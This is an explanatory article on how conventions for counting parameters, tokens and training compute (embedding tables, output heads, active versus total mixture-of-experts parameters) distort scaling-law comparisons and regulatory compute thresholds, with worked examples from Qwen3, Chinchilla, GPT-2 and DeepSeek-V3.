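# How reporting conventions for model size and compute skew capability comparisons

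## Parameters, tokens and training compute

Three numbers describe the scale of an AI language model: how many parameters it has, how many tokens of text its developer trained it on, and how many arithmetic operations the training took, known as training compute. Developers publish these numbers in technical reports, researchers plot them against test results, and lawmakers have written training compute into statute. However, two people can get different sizes for the same model by using different counting rules, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute.

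### Where the parameters sit

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives each item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The parameters are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of identically structured layers.

An embedding table turns the input text into vectors by storing one vector (a row of numbers) for each vocabulary item. The vectors then pass through repeated layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The output head then turns the last vector into a score for every vocabulary item. Some models "tie" the embedding table and output head, meaning that they use one table for both.

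Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, illustrates the proportions. The Qwen team (2025) reports a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, 36 layers, and separate input and output embedding matrices. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) lists vectors 4,096 numbers wide, a feed-forward width of 12,288 and 8.19 billion parameters in total. Each of the model's feed-forward blocks has three matrices, so multiplying 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 by the 36 layers gives most of that total.

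| Part of Qwen3-8B | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 151,669 × 4,096 | 0.62 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks | 36 × 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 5.44 billion |
| Attention blocks and small items | remainder | 1.51 billion |
| Output head | 4,096 × 151,669 | 0.62 billion |
| Total | | 8.19 billion |

The embedding table and the output head together make up 15% of this model's parameters. Qwen's model card lists 6.95 billion "non-embedding" parameters alongside the total, and the arithmetic shows that this figure excludes the output head as well as the embedding table.

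### Tokens and the training loop

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes as one unit. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and the number of tokens depends on how it does this. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

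Training repeats one short cycle. The computer feeds a batch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (the forward pass). It then measures the model's error, called the loss, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The computer then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss (the backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan and colleagues typically made 250,000 of these adjustments, each using a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens.

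### The 6ND rule

Almost all the arithmetic in this cycle consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters, so a short formula can estimate it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the formula from a single matrix.

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter in a weight matrix by one number from the incoming vector and adds the product to a running sum. This takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

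Going backward, the computer has two things to work out at the same matrix. One is how the loss would change if each parameter changed, which determines the adjustment. The other is how the loss would change if the matrix's input had been different, because the calculation for the layer before starts from that result. Each of the two is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one and costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore costs 4, and the whole cycle 6. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is

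C ≈ 6 × N × D

Updating the parameters also takes compute, but it happens only once per batch. Spread over half a million tokens, the amount is negligible, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* usually leaves it out. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a decimal point. The count depends on convention, because chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. Epoch AI warns that some measuring tools count the pair as a single operation, which halves the total.

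For a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the figures that Qwen gives for Qwen3-8B, the rule yields

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The approximation omits the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another in the attention blocks, because those comparisons involve no parameters. For a transformer of typical proportions, How To Scale Your Model estimates this extra compute, as a fraction of the rest, as the passage length divided by eight times the vector width. Qwen trained on passages of 4,096 tokens for roughly 35 of the 36 trillion tokens, with vectors 4,096 wide, so the extra compute was one eighth of the rest. In the last stage, Qwen lengthened the passages to 32,768 tokens, where the comparisons took as much compute as everything else together, but that stage covered only hundreds of billions of tokens. The approximation also overcounts compute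 for the embedding table, because the table's parameters are part of N but looking up a row takes no arithmetic.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the 6ND rule against a term-by-term count of training compute for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND estimate. The rule is therefore accurate to within about 10% for ordinary models and fairly short passages.

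### An amount and a speed

FLOP counts the operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip can perform per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The Qwen3-8B run would have occupied about 9,000 of these chips for a week at peak speed, which no real training run sustains.

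Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the combined achieved speed of all the chips by the duration of the run. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, equates this product with 6ND, the estimate from parameters and tokens. Older papers also measure total compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Qwen3-8B run took about 20,000 petaflop/s-days.

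### Why inputs stand in for capability

Nobody wants a model for its parameter count. People compare models by what went into them because those inputs predict, within limits, how well a model performs. The evidence is a family of fitted formulas called scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the final loss L followed

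L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^b is the further loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The researchers estimated all five constants from the data, putting E at 1.69, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore shrinks the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by a little less.

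Ranking DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla by parameter count would put the weaker model first. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with about the same compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the fitted constants to more decimal places. With those constants, the formula's size term is 0.05 for Gopher and 0.09 for Chinchilla, and its data term is 0.22 for Gopher and 0.14 for Chinchilla. The predicted loss is therefore lower for Chinchilla, at 1.92 against 1.97. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, over seven points more than Gopher.

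The law's form has changed less than its constants. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier arrived at a different division of compute between parameters and tokens, which Pearce and Song attribute largely to the omission of embedding parameters from N. A later re-analysis of DeepMind's data changed E from 1.69 to 1.82. Researchers still fit the same equation, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), and still pair it with 6ND. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the equation's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates from small training runs to large ones, the use that matters most to anyone planning or regulating a large run.

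Training compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, when nobody outside has had a chance to test the model. Heim and Koessler add that it is cheap to calculate, is a single number that does not become outdated as benchmarks do, and rises with the cost of training. On an optimistic assumption about chip rental, they estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They favour compute as a first filter for regulators but call it a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these correlations is loose.

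### What the simple picture leaves out

The formula describes pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a large and varied body of text. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour and reasoning, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models, more data and more compute in initial training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. N and D do not reflect gains from these last two sources.

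The 6ND figure for a new model also leaves out the operations that older or larger models performed to help train it. Some developers use synthetic data, which is training data that a model generated. Qwen used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code for Qwen3. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", as Qwen did for the smaller Qwen3 models.

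A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. These differ because the model contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The largest Qwen3 model has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token, so it stores 235 billion parameters but only 22 billion are active for any one token.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to produce answers. It covers only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer use far more of it per question. Inference compute also affects how developers choose N and D. DeepMind sized Chinchilla to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500.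 For the same training compute, a larger model trained on fewer tokens would reach a lower loss, but a small model needs less compute each time someone uses it.

### Three comparisons at stake

Comparing models by parameter count alone can mislead, because a smaller model may have taken more compute to train. Qwen reports that Qwen3-8B performs about as well as the older Qwen2.5-14B before post-training, with little more than half the parameters. This looks like a gain in efficiency, but Qwen also doubled its training text between the two generations. If Qwen2.5-14B was trained on all of the smaller collection, its training took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B.

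Year-over-year comparisons can have the same problem. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold (between four and six times) a year since 2020. At that pace, a change in reporting habits that doubled everyone's totals would look like five months of growth.

Small differences in how compute is counted can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, at about a sixth of that, is clearly below the threshold. But if the 6ND rule puts a training run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, adding one eighth for the attention comparisons takes it just over. Outsiders often lack the information to make even this calculation. When Epoch AI looked for models above the threshold, some developers had disclosed too little for a direct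 estimate, so it inferred the training compute of their language models from benchmark scores.

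## Counting or excluding the embedding table

The embedding table and the output head hold 15% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B, but they can hold more than 90% in a very small language model. Researchers fit scaling laws mostly to small models, which cost less to train, and extrapolate to large ones. Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count therefore has the largest proportional effect on the models that supply most of the data. In 2020, this choice contributed to a scaling law that led developers to build models too large for the amount of text used to train them.

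### Two laws for dividing a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Under the 6ND rule, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on with the same compute. Researchers describe the best model size as a power law in compute, N ∝ C^a, so ten times the compute multiplies the best size by 10^a. Under the same rule, the number of tokens grows as C^(1−a).

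Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, estimated the exponent a at 0.73. Under their law, ten times the compute is best spent on a model about five times as large and only about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so by their estimates model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute. The gap is wider at a thousand times the compute, where an exponent of 0.73 gives a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.50 gives 32 times as much of each.

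Developers at first followed the 2020 law's recommendations. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write that the law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, then outperformed Gopher with about the same compute.

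Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, more direct test. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the predicted optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under their own analysis. They trained one model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model performed better.

### Why the 2020 study left the table out

Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table for an empirical reason. When they plotted loss against total parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. The curves merged into one after they left out the embedding table and a smaller table that stores one vector for each position in the text, except for models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

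One of the smallest models in that plot had two layers and vectors 128 numbers wide. Its layers hold about 0.4 million parameters by the study's formula, 12 × layers × width². Its embedding table, with 50,257 vocabulary items, holds another 6.4 million. The model therefore has 6.8 million parameters in total, but it performs far worse than a deeper model of the same total size. The researchers took the pattern as a sign that developers could shrink the table without hurting performance.

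"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) excludes the embedding table from model size and also leaves the output head out of total compute, even though its list of operations includes the head, at 2 × width × vocabulary operations per token. Porian and colleagues suggest that this probably happened because the 2020 models tied the head to the embedding table, so the head had no parameters of its own and was easy to overlook. In the study's two-layer model, the head takes about 12.9 million operations per token in the forward pass and the matrices in the layers take about 0.8 million, so the reported compute omits most of the operations.

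### Rebuilding the 2020 result from the 2022 law

Pearce and Song calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found, if Chinchilla's law were true, by studying small models and counting only non-embedding parameters. The main calculation used figures published in the two earlier papers and needed no new training runs.

They began with a formula for the total. If models keep roughly the same proportions as they grow, the number of parameters in the layers rises with the cube of the width. The embedding table has one row per vocabulary item, so it rises only in direct proportion to the width. It follows that the table grows as the cube root of the rest:

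N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3)

Here N is the non-embedding count, and ω (omega) is a constant that depends on the size of the vocabulary and the proportions of the model. Fitting the formula to DeepMind's list of Chinchilla-study models, which had a vocabulary of 32,000, gave ω = 47,491. When Pearce and Song let the data choose the power as well, it came out at 0.34, very close to one third. The formula gives these sizes for the table:

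| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding table | Table's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.2 million | 96% |
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |
| 70 billion | 196 million | 0.3% |

A model has equal numbers of embedding and non-embedding parameters when it has ω^1.5, or just over 10 million, of each. That size is well within the range Kaplan and colleagues studied, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

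Pearce and Song then put this formula into Chinchilla's loss law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is total parameters. (The constants a and b are separate from the budget exponent.) The best division of a compute budget C makes the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate. In a tiny model, making the layers eight times larger only doubles the total, because the embedding table dominates and grows as the cube root of the layers' size. The size term therefore falls about a third as fast as it would in a large model. To compensate, the layers' parameter count has to grow roughly as the cube of D. Since compute is proportional to that count times D, the count grows roughly as C^(3/4).

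The apparent exponent therefore depends on the range of model sizes examined. With the constants from Epoch AI's re-analysis of the Chinchilla data, Pearce and Song's formula gives about 0.76 for the tiniest models and 0.51 for very large ones. It goes higher in between, reaching about 0.85 at the even split. No single power law describes the whole range, but one can appear to fit a limited part of it well.

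Finally, they simulated training curves for 20 models spread across the 2020 study's range of sizes and fitted one power law to the most efficient points. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with those published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the exponent is near 0.50 when the law is expressed in total parameters.

Pearce and Song checked the result by training five extremely small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, that read only 16 tokens at a time. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 with total counts and 0.74 with non-embedding counts. Even if the embedding table took up all 0.8 million parameters of the smallest model, a vocabulary of 50,257 would leave room for vectors only about 16 numbers wide. The experiment shows the distortion near its largest, but gives little evidence of how much remains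 in the larger models of the 2020 study.

The counting rule also affected forecasts of how much additional compute lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues modeled the total loss as proportional to C^−0.057, with no floor. In Chinchilla's law, only the loss above a floor E falls with compute, as about C^−0.16 to C^−0.18. Pearce and Song again simulated Chinchilla's law with small models and non-embedding compute, fitted Kaplan's form without a floor, and got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069. Most of this disagreement also came from how the two groups counted and fitted.

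### Correcting one thing at a time

Porian and colleagues repeated the 2020 study and then corrected it step by step. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, using models of 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Their models had separate input and output tables, and their definition of N includes the output table but not the input table.

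| Set-up, with each correction added in turn | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output head counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting the head made the largest difference on both collections. Leaving it out removed 93.5% of N for the smallest model but only 8.4% for the largest, so the error changed the slope of the line.

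The other corrections concern the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. With a small compute budget, the best training length for a small model was about that many tokens or fewer, so training ended before the warmup finished. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

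After the warmup, developers usually lower the learning rate gradually. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this decline had skewed the 2020 study's exponent, because the study spread it over about 131 billion tokens however short the run. When Porian and colleagues matched the decline to the length of each run, the exponent changed by only 0.03. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, switching from the 2020 schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts a decrease.

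The last correction tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size. With the 2020 study's batches of half a million tokens, the small models had received only a few hundred parameter updates each. This tuning brought the exponent to about 0.50, even with the learning rate held constant during training.

### How much of the gap comes from counting

On OpenWebText2, counting the head accounts for 0.165 of the 0.346 drop in the exponent, or 48%. On RefinedWeb, the share is 38%. Pearce and Song attribute much more to counting. In their experiment, changing the counting method moved the exponent by 0.25, slightly more than the difference between the published figures of 0.73 and 0.50.

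Part of this disagreement comes from the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues' paper gives two exponents for the best model size, 0.88 from the raw runs and 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues began near the raw figure, so they had a larger difference to explain. They also reproduced the corrected figure, getting 0.717 on RefinedWeb with tuned settings, the long warmup and no output head in the count. Counting the head and shortening the warmup together lower the exponent from 0.717 to 0.497, but they did not report the separate effect of each change from that point. The percentages might also depend on the order of the corrections.

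Porian and colleagues' estimate of the effect's size deserves more weight because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song, at roughly the scale of the 2020 study, and found the warmup problem that Pearce and Song missed. Counting was the largest single cause, but a researcher who corrected only the count would still have found an exponent of about 0.70 and advised developers to build models that were too large.

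### Memory, knowledge and operations

Whether to count the embedding table depends on what the parameter count is meant to measure, which could be how much memory a model needs, how much it has learned, or how much arithmetic it performs.

Every stored parameter takes up memory, including those in the embedding tables. Qwen3-8B has separate input and output embedding tables, which together hold about 1.24 billion parameters and take up 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with tied tables stores a single copy and needs half as much memory for them.

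Pearce and Song argue for counting the embedding table in model size because its vectors capture real properties of language. They cite work that breaks word vectors down into factors with recognisable meanings. They see no reason to exclude a table that does more than translate tokens into vectors of the right length. Kaplan and colleagues' curves support excluding it, since models with the same layers performed about equally well whatever the size of their tables. Both positions can be right, because a table can hold useful information and still contribute less per parameter than the layers do.

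Looking up a row of the embedding table at the input takes almost no arithmetic, but the output head takes the usual six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer multiplies the final vector by every row of the head.

Tying the input and output embedding tables saves memory but no arithmetic. The model only looks up entries in the shared table at the input, but it must multiply by the full table at the output, just as it would with separate tables. N in the 6ND rule should therefore always include the output head. This makes N the total parameter count if the tables are tied, or the total minus the input table if they are separate.

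Studies that count "all parameters" do not all treat the embedding table the same way. In their detailed compute tally, Hoffmann and colleagues count the input lookup as a full matrix multiplication, although the computer only copies one row of the table for each token. They note that the table contributes little to the size or compute of large models.

### Two models near a line

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a width of 768, so Kaplan's formula gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million non-embedding parameters. The embedding table adds 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, and the position table adds 0.8 million, for a total of 124 million. Including both tables makes the reported size 46% larger, which also changes any recommendation expressed per parameter. For example, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives 2.5 billion tokens with the total count and 1.7 billion with the non-embedding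 count. The total is the better figure for calculating compute because GPT-2 also uses its embedding table to compute its output.

A similar gap can put a model on either side of a regulatory line. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models. "Model C" has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, so the 6ND rule gives

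6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is above 10²³ FLOP, the amount past which the guidelines generally treat a language model as a general-purpose one. The figures match Qwen3-0.6B, which Qwen's model card lists at 0.6 billion parameters in total and 0.44 billion without embeddings. Another model in the annex, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, matches the next model in the same family. With the non-embedding count, the sum becomes

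6 × (0.44 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.95 × 10²³ FLOP

and the model falls below the line.

The larger figure is right because this model ties its tables, using a single table for both the input embeddings and the output head. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters as tied and the larger ones as untied. The parameter counts are consistent with this. Qwen3-0.6B has vectors 1,024 numbers wide, so one table for its 151,669 vocabulary items holds 0.155 billion parameters, which is about the difference between the two figures on the card. Two separate tables would hold twice as many. The output head's multiplications over 36 trillion tokens come to about 0.34 × 10²³ FLOP, which the non-embedding count leaves out.

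The total is not always the right count, however. If Qwen had trained the same model with separate tables, the total would have been about 0.75 billion parameters and the rule would have given 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, although the computer would have done almost exactly the same arithmetic. The three models compare as follows, in billions of parameters:

| Model | Tables | Total | Without table and head | Used in multiplications |
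|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | tied | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | tied | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | separate | 8.19 | 6.95 | 7.57 |

For Qwen3-8B, the total overstates the parameters that do arithmetic by 8%, and the non-embedding count understates them by 8%.

The guidelines are unclear about whether to count embeddings. They define the number in the formula as the total number of parameters, but they cite Kaplan and colleagues, who used the same formula without embeddings. A footnote also calls the result "non-embedding compute". A developer who followed the citation could arrive at the lower figure for Model C in good faith. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, but 0.95 × 10²³ plus 30% is 1.24 × 10²³, which is still below 1.3 × 10²³.

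Neither figure includes the arithmetic for comparing tokens in the attention blocks. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this work adds a fraction equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the vector width, which is one third for passages of 4,096 tokens in a model this narrow. This raises even the lower figure to about 1.27 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-0.6B falls below the threshold only if someone leaves out both the output head and the attention comparisons.

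The same footnote is meant to set out when a developer can ignore those comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues' test was whether the vector width exceeds one twelfth of the passage length. The guidelines instead use the number of parameters, which exceeds one twelfth of the passage length in practically every language model.

### Current practice and larger vocabularies

Researchers have not settled on one convention. Pearce and Song recommend that studies report total parameters and total compute. Porian and colleagues count the head but leave out a separate input table, which follows the arithmetic more closely. They also report that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared measures in 2024, the one that best predicted loss at large scale included the attention comparisons and ignored the head, so an accurate count of the arithmetic may not be the best predictor of loss.

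Pearce and Song list seven scaling studies from 2020 to 2024 that used non-embedding parameters or compute, and three that used totals. This sorting is uncertain because the term "non-embedding" doesn't specify whether the output head is counted. For example, their non-embedding group includes a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, but Porian and colleagues report that Hu's count includes the output head, as their own does.

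Counting or excluding the embedding table matters little for models of the size DeepMind trained. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested three sets of parameter counts for the Chinchilla models: the reported counts, counts from a standard formula, and counts from the formula that best fits the reported ones. The recommended ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter with all three. Most of the Chinchilla models had more than 500 million parameters, and at that size the table is about 7% of the total by Pearce and Song's formula.

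Chinchilla's form of the law has become the default, but its exponent of 0.50 does not hold everywhere. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) accept that counting and training settings explain the old disagreement, but they object that Chinchilla's law adds a size term and a data term as if the two did not interact. The 2020 law had linked them. Restoring the link with one extra constant cut the error of their predictions by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On one set of training runs, their law predicts that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.55 for model size, but on another set the ratio rises. Data and architecture can therefore also change the exponent, though by less than the counting error did.

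Larger vocabularies make the old problem relevant again. Chinchilla's vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and GPT-2's had 50,257, while Qwen3's has 151,669. The constant ω grows in proportion to the vocabulary, and the number of non-embedding parameters at which the embedding table equals the rest of the model grows as ω^1.5. With Chinchilla's proportions, using Qwen3's vocabulary raises that number from 10 million to about 107 million. Using separate input and output tables as well raises it to about 300 million.

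Many current scaling studies train models of that size. Videau and colleagues' runs start at 134 million parameters, and they recommend saving compute by fitting laws mainly to small models and short runs. With a large vocabulary, those fits would rely heavily on models whose embedding tables hold a third or more of the parameters, so including or excluding the tables could again change the slope.

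The count also matters when researchers redesign the embedding tables, or when developers add lookup tables that they leave out of a model's advertised size. *onóna* (2026) compares a standard model, which has one tied table, with versions that have different vocabulary tables, using 40 training tokens per parameter. If each version's own parameter count had set its token budget, versions with more table parameters would also have trained on more text. For instance, with vectors 768 numbers wide, a second table of GPT-2's vocabulary would add 39 million parameters and so 1.5 billion tokens, increasing a 142-million-parameter model's budget by about a quarter. The study instead sets every version's budget by the standard model's parameter count, so all versions of a given size train on the same amount of text.

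## Total, active and effective parameters

Including the embedding table increases the reported size of a large model by a few percent. In a mixture-of-experts model, counting every stored parameter can give a size 30 times as large as counting only the parameters that process a given token.

### How one model gets two sizes

In a "dense" model, every token passes through the same feed-forward blocks. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small trained component called a router picks a few experts for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router scores every expert for the token, and how the model sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores, multiplies each expert's output by a weight from the router, and adds up the results. Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every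 token.

With n experts to choose from and k chosen for each token, the two counts are

P_total = P_always + n × P_expert

P_active = P_always + k × P_expert

P_always is the number of parameters that every token uses, such as those in the attention blocks and the output head, and P_expert is the number of parameters in one expert.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers have 256 routed experts, of which each token uses 8, plus one shared expert. The layer dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) are enough to rebuild both figures, here in billions:

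| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention blocks, in 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks, in 3 layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output head | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Embedding table | 0.9 | one row |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

Each token uses about 3% of the routed experts but 5.5% of the parameters, because the attention blocks and the output head run for every token.

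Model names are a poor guide to either count. The name "Mixtral 8x7B" suggests 56 billion parameters, but the model has 47 billion because its eight experts share one set of attention blocks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion. The gap between total and active parameters has widened. In Tao and colleagues' list, Mixtral (2023) stores 3.6 times as many parameters as it uses for a token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) stores 33 times as many. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, the total count grew 2.4-fold, while the active count grew by only a third.

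Developers also disagree about what "active" covers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion total parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active under Nvidia's convention, which leaves out the input embedding table. Including the table raises the active count by 13%, to 3.75 billion. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses "active" for the weights of the routed experts alone. The same model has 1.38 billion active parameters by that definition, from 6 experts of about 10 million parameters in each of 23 layers. Nvidia's convention is the best of the three for estimating compute, since the input table needs almost no arithmetic.

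### DeepSeek-V3 and the 10²⁵ threshold

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives two very different results:

Active: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Total: 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first is a third of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and the second is six times the threshold.

The rule should use the active parameter count. When the router does not send a token to an expert, the computer performs none of the rule's six operations on that expert's parameters for that token.

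DeepSeek's hardware figures rule out the larger result. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. To perform 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, each GPU would have needed to sustain 6.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about three times its peak speed even in 8-bit arithmetic. The smaller result requires 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per GPU, well below that peak.

The European Commission's guidelines also imply that compute for a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, though a quick reader could miss this. Their version of the 6ND rule uses total parameters, but it applies only to "some dense" language models. Their method for neural networks in general is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which depend on the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

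### Memory and cost per token

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, because any token may require any expert. The name of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B gives both counts. According to Google, the model activates about 4 billion parameters per token but needs all 26 billion in memory to run quickly.

Active parameters determine the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The time this takes also depends on how fast the chip can fetch parameters from memory, and that depends on how many tokens it processes together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected number of experts that a batch of b tokens will use in one layer:

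n × (1 − (1 − k/n)^b)

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts, so 32 tokens processed together use about 163 different experts, and 100 tokens use about 245. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model from memory at every step, even though each token uses a small part of it.

In a batch of 100 tokens, all 100 would share each parameter the chip fetched for a dense model, while each routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 serves about three on average. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026), a paper from the chip maker AMD, estimates that with inputs of 128,000 tokens, a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could produce 4.5 times as many tokens per second on the same hardware. This figure comes from a cost model and depends on how large a dense model would have to be to match V3. Epoch AI's looser rule is that a mixture-of-experts model costs less to run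 than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but more than one with the same active count.

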